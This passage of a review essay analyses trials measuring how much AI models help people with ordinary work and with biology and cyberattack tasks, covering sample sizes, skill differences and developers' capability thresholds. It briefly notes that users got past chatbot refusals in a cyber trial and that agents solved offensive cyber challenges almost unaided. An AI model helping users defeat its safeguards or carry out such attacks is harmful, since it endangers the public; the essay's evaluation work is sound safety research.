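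Command R+ came last when the models named conditions on their own but first in conversation with users, though the differences in conversation could be due to chance. Bean and colleagues also found that neither medical exam questions nor AI-simulated patients predicted well how real users would do.

Benchmarks did slightly better in an earlier study of programmers, *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024). In that study, 243 people, mostly computer science students, had 35 minutes to solve short coding problems with one of seven models or without AI. Some models suggested code as the person typed, and others answered questions in a chat window.

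People took about 400 seconds per task without AI and about 10 seconds longer with CodeLlama-7b, the weakest model family. They saved 64 seconds with CodeLlama-34b, 78 with GPT-3.5 and 60 with GPT-4o. Users therefore worked faster with a higher-scoring model at the low end of the benchmark range, but large score differences among the stronger models made little difference to their speed. The chat version of GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b on a standard coding benchmark, but its users were only 8.3% faster, with an interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster.

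### The model's share of the variance

The table gives these results in standard deviations of the outcome in each trial. Most figures are approximate, and some assume that equal numbers of people used each model.

| Trial and outcome | Access effect | Between-model effect | Model's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riedl and Weidmann, single answers | 0.32 to 0.48 SD | 0.12 to 0.16 SD | Under 1% |
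| Jahani and colleagues, image similarity | No group without AI | 0.19 SD | 0.9% |
| Merali (2024), translation grades | 0.14 SD | 0.18 SD per tenfold compute | 2.4% |
| Merali (2025), grades | 0.34 SD | About 0 per tenfold compute | About 0 |
| Bean and colleagues, level of care | About 0 | Under 0.1 SD | Under 0.2% |
| Mozannar and colleagues, time per task | Up to 0.5 SD | 0.6 SD, best against worst | 5% |

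For Merali's trials, the last column gives only the share that training compute explains, but models trained with the same compute can differ in quality.

The remainder in each row includes luck, differences between tasks and disagreement between graders, as well as differences between users. This is why, in Riedl and Weidmann's study, the AI model accounts for under 1% of the variance in single answers but 4% to 16% of the variance in people's ability with AI, a measure that leaves out luck and the difficulty of the questions. Their data give the best direct comparison of models with users, and users clearly account for more of the variance.

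But the result depends on which models the researchers chose. In the programming study, nearly all of the model's 5% share comes from CodeLlama-7b. Without it, the share falls to about 0.3%, even though the programmers vary just as much. A trial that included a model unable to do the task could make the choice of model look more important than the user.

### Why comparing models takes more people

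Two models that both help will usually differ from each other by less than either differs from no AI. By the earlier rule of thumb, detecting a 0.5 SD effect of AI access takes about 63 people per arm, while detecting a 0.15 SD difference between two models takes about 700.

Mozannar and colleagues had only about 25 to 35 people for each model. Task times had a standard deviation of 153 seconds, so with 30 people per model, a difference between two models had to be about 110 seconds for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. None of the models saved that much time even compared with having no AI. The lack of a significant difference between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 therefore doesn't show that they were equally useful. Mozannar and colleagues also tested GPT-4o later than the other models, so its comparison with GPT-3.5 wasn't fully randomised.

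Testing more models makes it harder to compare any two of them. Merali's later trial tested 13 models, which make 78 pairs, with only about two dozen AI users per model. Merali instead fitted a trend across all the models, which uses everyone's data. The trend can show whether models with more compute tend to help more, but not whether one model is better than another.

Letting each person use both models would remove stable differences in skill from the comparison. It would also avoid the problem METR had with developers who refused to work without AI. Riedl and Weidmann point out that it could show whether some people work especially well with a particular model, which they couldn't test because each of their participants used only one. Participants would still need time to adjust to each model, given how much the image-generator users changed their prompts.

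A smaller trial may be enough when a new model is much better than the old one. In METR's pilot, people worked about 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6, a far larger difference than Merali found for a tenfold increase in compute.

### Whether better models will make users' skill matter less

One forecast is that better models will need less from their users, so differences in skill will shrink. Jahani and colleagues express this in a simple mathematical model. People keep improving their prompts until further effort isn't worth it, and the quality of the result, where 1 is perfect, is then:

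quality = 1 − k / (θ × s)

Here θ is the model's capability, s is the user's skill at prompting and k is the cost of effort. Suppose k is 0.1 and two users have skills of 0.5 and 1:

| Model's capability | Less skilled user | More skilled user | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Doubling the model's capability halves the gap, because the better user has less room to improve.

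Their experiment gives this some support. The published coefficients suggest that the advantage of DALL-E 3 was about half as large for the top tenth of performers as for the bottom tenth. This assumes the researchers numbered the tenths from 10 to 100, which fits the average effect. But they seem to have ranked people by their results in the experiment, not by a pretest. The pattern therefore shows that scores were closer together with DALL-E 3, but it doesn't show that less skilled people gained more.

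Merali's finding that slower translators gained most from extra compute is better evidence, because Merali measured their speed beforehand. Riedl and Weidmann also found that a given advantage in solo ability raised performance only about half as much when people had AI.

The rival forecast is that users' skill will stay important because people will give better models harder tasks and longer stretches of work. The same formula is consistent with this. If making a task twice as hard halves θ, then the gap between users stays the same when a model twice as capable is used on tasks twice as hard.

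Riedl and Weidmann expect stronger models to make skill at working with AI more valuable. In their data, this skill helped more on questions that the AI tended to get right. This evidence is indirect because it compares questions that were easier or harder for the AI, rather than stronger and weaker models. When they compared the two models directly, neither favoured people who were better or worse at working alone. Merali's finding that users spoiled the best models' work also suggests that knowing when to leave an answer unchanged could become more valuable.

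These experiments all used chatbots or image generators, not agents that can work for hours. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. People typically made most decisions about what to do, and the agent made most decisions about how to do it. The agent did more work per instruction for people with more expertise in the subject.

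This fits the view that skill stays important when people delegate more, but doesn't test that view. Experts may have chosen tasks that suited an agent, and more work per instruction isn't necessarily better work. A proper test would measure people's skill beforehand, randomly assign them an older or a newer agent, and have them do both a fixed task and the most ambitious task they are willing to try.

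For now, the case that differences between users will shrink is stronger for fixed tasks, where a good model soon leaves users little to improve. There is too little experimental evidence to say whether this will also happen on tasks that expand as models improve. The two forecasts can both be right if skill at doing the task becomes less valuable but users still need skill to choose and check the work.

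### Why old rankings expire

Even a well-run comparison of models goes out of date quickly. Within a year of finding that AI slowed developers, METR thought that newer tools were probably helping them more. GPT-4o, used in three of the trials above, is now far behind the best models, and DALL-E 2 was already the older model when Jahani and colleagues tested it.

The ranking of two developers' models may not carry over to their successors, because it also reflects the product people use each model through. DALL-E 3 lost 58% of its advantage over DALL-E 2 when GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts, often by adding details they hadn't asked for. Merali's participants used a plain chat window with little access to tools, which may have held back models that were good at using them.

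Tasks can also be too short to show an improvement. A model that can work on a large project for a day may do no better than a weaker model on short coding problems, even if the two differ greatly in ordinary use. To track progress, researchers can repeat the same tasks in each new trial, add some harder ones, and include one arm that uses a model from the previous trial, as long as the developer keeps that model available.

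## Skill and AI access in biology and cybersecurity trials

Governments and AI developers sponsor uplift trials in biology and cybersecurity because they worry that AI will help people carry out attacks. Some of these trials found an effect of AI that was clearly distinguishable from the differences between participants, and others didn't. The result seems to depend largely on how much of the task the model could do by itself.

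### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the laboratory trial of novices by Hong and colleagues, the main outcome was success at three core tasks out of the five. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate with only the internet, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

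The trial was this imprecise mainly because the tasks were so hard. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if it tripled them. Doubling the odds would have meant a success rate of about 12%, or only four or five more people succeeding.

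On the individual tasks, AI users mostly did somewhat better:

| Task | Success rate with AI, divided by rate without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Production of a harmless virus | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

The best evidence of a benefit comes from cell culture, where 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). AI users also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without it, a statistically significant difference. But people decided whether to keep attending after they knew which arm they were in, so the groups in that comparison are no longer fully randomized.

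After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, with a term for each participant's skill. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, their estimate was 1.32, even though slightly fewer AI users completed them. It is higher than the raw ratio because the model also uses participants' results in the separate tasks.

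The AI group also did better when partial progress was counted. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached every step except the last step of molecular cloning.

### Reasoning ability compared with AI

In the same data, statistical models with a term for each person's skill predicted the results clearly better than models without one, which gives some idea of how much skill mattered. By a rough calculation from the published measures of fit, adding that term raised the probability assigned to the actual result from 62% to 67% in a typical case.

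People who succeeded at one task were therefore more likely to succeed at others, but skill was only part of the reason. Each person's results were also more alike because the researchers counted people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures, and because nobody could attempt virus production without first succeeding at cell culture. The skill term still improved predictions when the researchers excluded people with poor attendance.

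The published tables don't give the estimated spread in skill, but they include results from a nonverbal reasoning test. In the control arm, the odds of success at cell culture were 1.95 times as high for each additional standard deviation on this test. Across both arms, they were 1.91 times as high (interval 1.24 to 2.94). The success rates were 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without it, which implies that AI multiplied the odds by about 1.8 (interval roughly 0.9 to 3.5).

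These odds ratios measure different things, although they are almost equal. The ratio for AI compares the half of the participants who had it with the half who didn't. A similar comparison for reasoning is between the top and bottom halves of scorers, whose averages are about 1.6 SD apart. That gives an odds ratio of about 2.8.

Reasoning ability accounts for roughly 10% of the variance in cell culture results and AI access for about 2%. This one trait seems to have mattered more than AI access, although the intervals are wide enough that the reverse could be true. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from other kinds of skill, effort and luck.

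Only 127 participants took the reasoning test, and they took it at the end of the study. People who had spent eight weeks failing may have put less effort into the test, which would exaggerate the link between reasoning and success.

Previous experience of biology didn't detectably predict success at cell culture, but the participants were all novices, so their experience varied little. Experience might well matter a great deal in a trial that included trained biologists.

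Hong and colleagues also tested whether the AI's effect on cell culture depended on reasoning (p = 0.90), biology experience (p = 0.27) or self-reported experience with language models (p = 0.12), and found no sign that it did. But the interval for reasoning is wide. If AI multiplies an average person's odds by 1.8, the interval is consistent with AI multiplying the odds of someone whose reasoning is one SD above average by anything from 0.7 to 4.1.

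It is also unclear how much skill at using AI mattered. Some people hardly used the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to them. People who used AI more didn't have detectably better results, but heavy use is a poor measure of skill because people who are stuck may also ask more questions.

### Biology problems on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much clearer effect. They gave 57 novices biology problems that needed only a computer. The AI group could use several 2025 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the control group had the internet.

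In one of the researchers' two designs, ten people without a science background, with degrees in subjects such as English and film, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The published allocation of questions implies nearly 400 answers in total, or about 40 per person, if it counts both conditions together.

The other 47 people could program and had studied science or engineering. Most did a single long task, and the researchers randomly assigned them to do it with or without AI. Only about 15 people attempted each of these tasks, so differences in skill could easily affect the comparison.

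Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate overall (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high, rising from about 5% to just over 17%.

On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. On a test about working with human pathogens, they scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it. Both tests gave credit for a question only if the person judged every statement in it correctly, which is one reason the scores without AI were so low.

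AI access showed no benefit on one long task, where participants scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper the task was based on, which removed much of the searching that AI might have helped with.

The within-person design removes stable differences in skill among the ten people who answered the written questions. But ten is a small sample of novices, and these may not have been typical. Most were staff working on site, and some participants in the study had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, so they may have been better than most people at using AI. On the other hand, any lasting benefit from what they learned with AI would make the measured effect too small.

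Zhang and colleagues also plot the average for the top half of performers in each condition. This shows what good results looked like with and without AI, but not how much AI helped the more skilled novices. The researchers chose the top half by their scores in the study, which AI had already affected.

### When the model does better alone

On several tests, the models scored higher by themselves than novices did with their help:

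| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| Biology research tasks (LAB-Bench) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |

On the molecular biology test, novices scored about half of what a model could have given them. Similarly, in the medical advice study, models could identify the right answer but their users often didn't end up with it. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. About 83% of AI users tried to check the models' output, and about half said they were unsure which answer to trust when comparing models. Checking only helps people who can tell which answer is right, and novices often can't tell.

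Participants did beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, perhaps because they could spend up to four hours on a question and compare several models' answers. A few also found some of the exact questions online, which may have helped.

### Why one effect was clear and the other wasn't

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That is probably right, but there is also a statistical reason why some results were clearer than others.

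AI raised success at cell culture by 13.6 percentage points and accuracy on the computer problems by about 12. The cell culture result was uncertain because each person contributed only one success or failure, and success rates were near 50%, where random variation is greatest. The computer study had many more answers, and accuracy without AI was close to zero, so a 12-point rise was easier to distinguish from chance.

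Adjusting for skill would have helped only a little. If reasoning ability explains about 10% of the variance in cell culture results, even a perfectly timed reasoning test would have reduced the number of participants needed by only about 10%. The trial needed more participants, or a finer outcome measure than success or failure.

On the three core laboratory tasks combined, however, AI probably did help less than on the computer problems, and the small sample isn't the whole explanation. Without AI, 6.6% of people completed the laboratory tasks, close to the 5% accuracy on the computer problems. But the interval for AI's effect runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9, so a gain of 12 points is unlikely.

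One reason is that a chatbot can answer written questions but can't handle cells. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, presumably because videos show how to do the physical steps. The models also made mistakes that novices couldn't catch. On the cloning task, AI users requested their first materials sooner than the control group but requested the correct ones at about the same rate.

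The main laboratory outcome also required success at three tasks. AI that helps with one of them can't raise the final success rate much if most people still fail another. Romero-Severson and colleagues, in their pilot at Los Alamos, treated practical skill as a barrier that information alone may not remove.

A researcher on the larger laboratory trial writes in a post published by METR that such trials measure a model's capability combined with people's ability to use it. They may therefore underestimate what the model could do for someone who had learned to use it well. The trial cost $1.9 million and used models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best ones. The researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether results on faster tests still match what people can do.

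### Novices and experts

Neither of these studies gave AI to experts, but Zhang and colleagues compared AI-assisted novices with experts who had no AI. The novices scored higher on three of the four tests that had expert results. On the virology test, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%.

But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices could spend up to an hour and a half on the virology test. The result shows that novices with AI can do better on these questions than experts working quickly without it, but it doesn't show that AI closes the gap when both groups have it.

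In 2024, OpenAI tested 50 experts with PhDs and 50 students on questions about creating a biological threat. It randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised experts' scores by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness, and students' scores by 0.25 and 0.41. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes the overall effect on accuracy as mild at most and not statistically significant.

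These figures suggest that experts gained more, but the trial was far too small to establish this. With 25 people in each of the four groups, the difference between experts' and students' gains had to be at least about 1.1 SD for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. GPT-4 is also so old that the result is mainly of historical interest.

Anthropic's more recent trials found larger effects among experts. According to the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards, biologists with PhDs scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning task with the model as with the internet alone. In the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, experts averaged 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 without it. No plan in the later trial was fully workable.

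In the later result, experts gained 27 percentage points, compared with about 12 for novices in the computer study. The novices improved more relative to where they started, with accuracy about 3.5 times as high, compared with a score 1.7 times as high for the experts. The two studies used different tasks and models, so neither comparison shows who gains more from the same AI.

Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials with novices, using Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, also showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants. A trial with five people in each arm has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about two standard deviations, which is larger than almost any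 effect in the trials of ordinary work.

People with some training probably gain more from AI than complete novices do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Hong and colleagues think this may explain why AI has helped trained researchers in other laboratory projects more than it helped the novices in their own trial. Both suggestions fit the error-catching account, but testing them properly would require one trial that gives novices and trained biologists the same laboratory tasks.

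Such a trial would be hard to run because, according to the post published by METR, teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices and success is harder to define when the work is new. The post argues for piloting these studies now because the methods will take time to develop. A sensible first step might be to include biology students with some laboratory training, who are easier to recruit than experts and could still show whether basic knowledge changes the effect of AI.

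### Novices and technical users in a cyber trial

A recent cybersecurity trial did include people with different levels of skill. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested 157 people for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, participants attempted three simulated attacks, each a series of challenges, half of them with AI and half without. The AI users had chatbots based on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

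AI had no clear effect on whether people completed a whole attack. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher for novices with AI than for novices without it. Among participants with more technical skill, the difference was 5 points. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't statistically significant.

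We would expect this pattern if AI narrows skill gaps, and Aguirre and colleagues call it limited evidence that it does. If the trial had about 40 people in each combination of skill and AI access, the 95% interval for the 13-point difference between the two groups' gains would extend about 25 to 30 points in either direction, and so include zero.

Another problem with the speed figures is that they include only people who finished. AI may have helped some slower novices finish who would otherwise have given up. Their times would count in the AI group, while similar novices in the control group would be left out, which would make AI look less helpful than it was.

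Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Neither skill nor AI was enough for people to complete them, so these tasks provide little evidence about which matters more.

Novices gained most from AI on the opening questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as AI helping novices get started, by giving them some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. In the laboratory trial, AI users similarly got further through the steps but did not complete the core tasks more often.

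In the cyber trial, half of the AI users had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those users had to follow up three or more times. Getting past a refusal takes skill, so the safeguards may have added to the differences between users. By contrast, the models in the laboratory trial ran without their usual safety filters, and about 90% of the AI users in the computer-based biology study gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards.

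In work on defence, *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) found that a language model helped people most clearly with detecting intrusions, where they had less direct experience with that kind of data. This also seems to support the idea that AI fills gaps in skill. But the study compares different tasks rather than people of different skill doing the same task, and the model may have been better at detecting intrusions.

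### Competitions between human and AI teams

The company Hack The Box ran a much larger comparison in November 2025, a 72-hour contest with 36 security challenges. Human teams competed against teams of human-supervised AI agents. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 958 human teams and 120 AI teams attempted at least one challenge. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the human teams.

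Across all teams, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams. Among the top 5% of each group, it was only 1.69 times as high, and the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team. AI seems to improve weak performance much more than top performance.

However, nobody assigned teams to use AI. People who can set up an AI agent and enter it in a hacking contest may know more about security than the average entrant and may also be more determined. Part of the threefold advantage could therefore come from a difference in skill between the people behind the teams.

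The comparison at the top is also fragile, because the top 5% of 120 AI teams is six teams. The ratio has less room to grow among teams that already solve most of the challenges, since even a perfect AI would solve only 1.2 times as many as a human team that solves 30 of the 36. The contest is good evidence that supervised agents could compete with most human teams in late 2025, but it doesn't separate the effect of AI from the skill of the people using it.

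### When agents finish the task themselves

Some of the researchers on the UK cyber trial later gave its challenges to AI agents, using Claude Code with two models, Sonnet and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the earlier trial had eight hours for the challenges and almost never solved the harder ones, even with chatbots.

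The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and the researchers intervened only minimally, such as when a process got stuck. Security knowledge had therefore become almost unnecessary for these tasks. The trial of chatbot users had not settled whether AI narrows the gap between novices and technical users. That gap nearly disappears if both can hand the whole task to an agent that succeeds every time.

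However, the retest used newer models than the trial, and they worked as agents that could run commands themselves instead of telling a person what to type. The retest can't show how much each change contributed. It also had no human participants to compare, so it doesn't measure uplift in the usual sense. Novices might do worse than the researchers if they struggled to install the software, gave unclear instructions or interrupted an agent that was taking the right approach.

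These problems seem unlikely to make the challenges nearly as hard as they originally were. Sperisen and colleagues argue that the challenges are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code, and that chatbots can help people install it. That was true with the models publicly available in April 2026, and better ones have come out since.

The agents' success also means that these challenges can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one, or a skilled user from an unskilled one. Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests in which defenders actively try to detect and stop the attack, unlike the existing challenges, where the vulnerable systems don't respond to what an attacker does. Human skill may matter again in such tests, for example in deciding when to change tactics. But it would be harder to measure, because the result would also depend on the defenders' skill.

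## Whose uplift matters for a safety decision

Most uplift trials report an average over their volunteers. Serious biological and cyber attacks are rare, and the people who attempt them may be unusually capable or persistent. AI could therefore raise the risk a lot while hardly changing the average volunteer's score.

### Average gains and expected successes

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts at an attack. Untrained people make 990 of them, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and trained people make the other 10, each with a 10% chance. The table shows how many attempts should succeed:

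| | Untrained people | Trained people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| AI doubles untrained people's chance | 1.98 | 1.00 | 2.98 |
| AI doubles trained people's chance | 0.99 | 2.00 | 2.99 |

Doubling either group's chance of success adds about one successful attack. But if AI helped only trained people, a trial of untrained people would correctly show no effect on its participants, even though the expected number of successful attacks had risen by half.

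Rare successes are also hard to study. A trial would need about 23,500 untrained people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, but only about 200 trained people per arm to detect a rise from 10% to 20%. Researchers who study novices therefore have to set easier tasks or give credit for partial progress.

The expected number of extra successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the rise in the chance of success, so a large group can matter a great deal even if each person's chance rises only slightly. If AI raised the chance from 0.1% to 1% for 1,000 untrained people making one attempt each, it would add about nine successes. Raising the chance from 10% to 100% for ten trained people would add the same number.

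This calculation treats every success as equally harmful, although trained people might do more damage. It also assumes that AI doesn't change how many people try. A trial of volunteers can't test that assumption, because the researchers give everyone the task.

Persistence matters too, because someone with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 33% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. That person would probably fail in a trial that allows only one attempt.

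### Novices or trained people

The argument for recruiting novices is that there are many of them. If one person in a million wanted to carry out a mass attack, a country of 300 million would have about 300 such people, while a profession with 200,000 members would probably have none.

Some past attackers had scientific training. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had members with science degrees. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a US government biodefence researcher. But these cases show who could carry out attacks without help from AI, and AI may change that.

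The argument for recruiting trained people is that they are nearer to success, so their results should give an earlier warning. Suppose a project has ten steps. A trained person is stuck on two of them and a novice on all ten, and each can complete a difficult step only if the model's help works:

| Chance that the model's help works on a step | Trained person finishes | Novice finishes |
|---|---|---|
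| 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 64% | 11% |
| 95% | 90% | 60% |

By the time the model gives novices an 11% chance of success, it has already raised trained people's chance from zero to 64%, so a developer that waited for a clear result among novices would act late.

This warning may not come if the AI can do the whole task. In the retest of the UK cyber challenges, agents succeeded even though the researchers supplied almost no security knowledge, so novices and trained people might have become able to complete the challenges at nearly the same time.

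Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people with intermediate training for their planning study. Those who worked on the biological scenario had completed at least one college-level course in a field such as microbiology, but hadn't finished a biology degree. The researchers excluded people with no relevant training because they thought these people couldn't act on a model's instructions. That may be true, but an uplift trial should test whether AI assistance has that limit.

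They excluded experts partly because experts' existing ability would "inflate" the measured effect. In a randomised trial it wouldn't, because experts in the control arm have the same ability. Their better argument is that most developers' policies are about whether a model enables people who couldn't otherwise pose a threat, and experts' results don't show this.

The right population to study therefore depends on the decision. If a developer already assumes that its model helps novices and has added safeguards, another trial of novices is unlikely to change anything, and a trial of trained people will be more informative. If the developer is still deciding whether to add those safeguards, it needs results from novices, though results from trained people could show whether help for novices is likely to follow.

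### Who takes part in practice

Researchers can't recruit actual attackers. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, who described using students, professionals or subject experts instead. These participants' motives and constraints differ from an attacker's. Cost also limits whom researchers can recruit. One interviewee studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

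The interviews covered 16 studies, seven of which looked at least partly at misuse. Samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Most studies recruited whoever was available through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach. Some researchers preferred a hand-picked group because its members varied less and were less likely to drop out, even though it represented the population less well.

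Paskov and colleagues warn that policy decisions often depend on rare or hostile behaviour rather than average effects, and that readers may apply results to people the study never sampled. A larger convenience sample doesn't solve this problem, because it only gives a more precise average for the kind of person who answers a recruitment advertisement.

Payment can make volunteers a little more like determined attackers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests an hourly rate that suits participants' skills, plus bonuses for reaching milestones. But bonuses also give the control group a reason to use AI secretly.

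### What users do now and what they could do later

Participants also differ in how well they use AI, and that skill can change with time. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI might show little uplift at first but succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it.

Another interviewee thought that people often confuse how well users can do a task with AI today with how well they could do it with the same model after a few more years of practice. The second question usually matters more for safety. It is most pressing when a developer releases a model's weights publicly, because the developer can't withdraw the model once people have become better at using it.

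Practitioners deal with differences in AI-use skill by screening participants, stratifying them, training them or adjusting the results afterwards. These methods can produce very different estimates of uplift. Suppose 80% of the relevant population are ordinary users, who gain 5 points from AI, and 20% are practised users, who gain 25. Suppose also that a short course would raise ordinary users' gain to 15.

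| Approach | Estimated gain | Whom the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|
| Representative sample, no remedy | 9 | People as they are now |
| Screen for practised users | 25 | People who are already practised |
| Stratify by AI-use skill | 9 overall, with 5 and 25 reported separately | People as they are now, and each group |
| Train everyone | 17 | People who have taken the course |
| Reweight so that 80% are practised | 21 | A possible future population |

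Researchers can answer either question by adjusting the results afterwards. If they only add AI-use skill to the regression as a predictor of scores, they make the estimate more precise, but it still describes the sample they recruited. If they give practised users more weight, they are making a forecast, and they assume that people who become practised later will gain as much as people who are practised now. The forecast could be too high if today's practised users are unusually quick learners.

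Training all participants seems closer to the question about the future, but a few hours of training is a poor substitute for years of practice. Hong and colleagues gave all participants a four-hour course that included using models to interpret images, yet many people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph. The course may have made participants' skills more alike without bringing them close to those of an experienced user.

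Researchers could test the value of practice directly by randomly assigning some AI users to a much longer course. They can also report how well the model does alone, as Zhang and colleagues did. On written questions, which users can answer by copying, the model's own score is a rough lower estimate of what practised users could achieve. The score is a much weaker guide to what they could achieve in a laboratory, where someone still has to do the physical work.

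### How developers' thresholds use uplift results

Many AI developers have published policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, sets its "High" biological threshold at a model that gives "novice" actors meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Many trials use the word for people with less training, such as the participants in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, who had no background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. A trial that finds no effect on such people could miss an effect on novices as OpenAI defines them.

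A safety decision also requires a threshold for how much uplift matters. Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was at least 10% of the measure's range and statistically significant after correcting for testing many measures. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan with AI and when they used AI to revise an earlier plan. Only the radiological scenario met these criteria. They report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds after further training and changes to its content filter.

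Setting the criteria in advance made it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. But the criteria apply to group averages, which can hide a few dangerous plans. Suppose 45 people use AI, and it raises the experts' estimate of the chance of success from 10% to 90% for two of their plans but doesn't improve the rest. The average rises by only 3.6 percentage points, well below the required 10.

Gupta and colleagues also compared plans written with AI to historical plots. The plotters used an agent in 23 of 89 known biological plots, or about 26%. Technical experts gave the AI-assisted biological plans an average 7% chance of delivering an agent. This comparison puts the plans' quality in context, but it doesn't measure uplift, because it leaves out the plans people wrote without AI.

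Anthropic has looked at individual plans as well as averages. *CB Threat Models*, which summarizes its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that no participant in one trial produced a plan that graders considered both highly uplifted and credibly executable. *RSP Evaluations* reports that participants in the virology trial averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the older Opus 4.6, and that none produced a complete protocol. Judging by the averages, the newer model probably helped more, but the absence of a complete protocol is more relevant to whether anyone came close to success.

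A small trial that looks for a single successful plan will probably miss a rare success. If none of *n* people succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That limit is 3% for 100 people, but the approximation is less accurate for ten, where the exact limit is 26%.

The focus has also moved from novices towards experts. Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds make known biological or chemical weapons. Its higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, this threshold used to cover help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, but now requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the work.

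Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the two wordings seem to call for different trials. Researchers could test a model against the older wording by comparing expert teams with and without AI. To test it against the newer one, they would need to compare teams that have AI with teams that have a leading specialist. A model could help every expert team considerably and still fall short of the new threshold.

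*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but objects that the decision may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. With so few people, differences in skill at using AI are a serious problem. If one expert in five knew how to get dangerous help from a model, a random group of three would have a 51% chance of including no one who did.

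*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding warning levels between the two thresholds, based on whether a model removes particular bottlenecks. Trials of trained people would suit this approach because they could show which difficult steps AI makes easier before anyone can complete the whole project.

### How to read a null result

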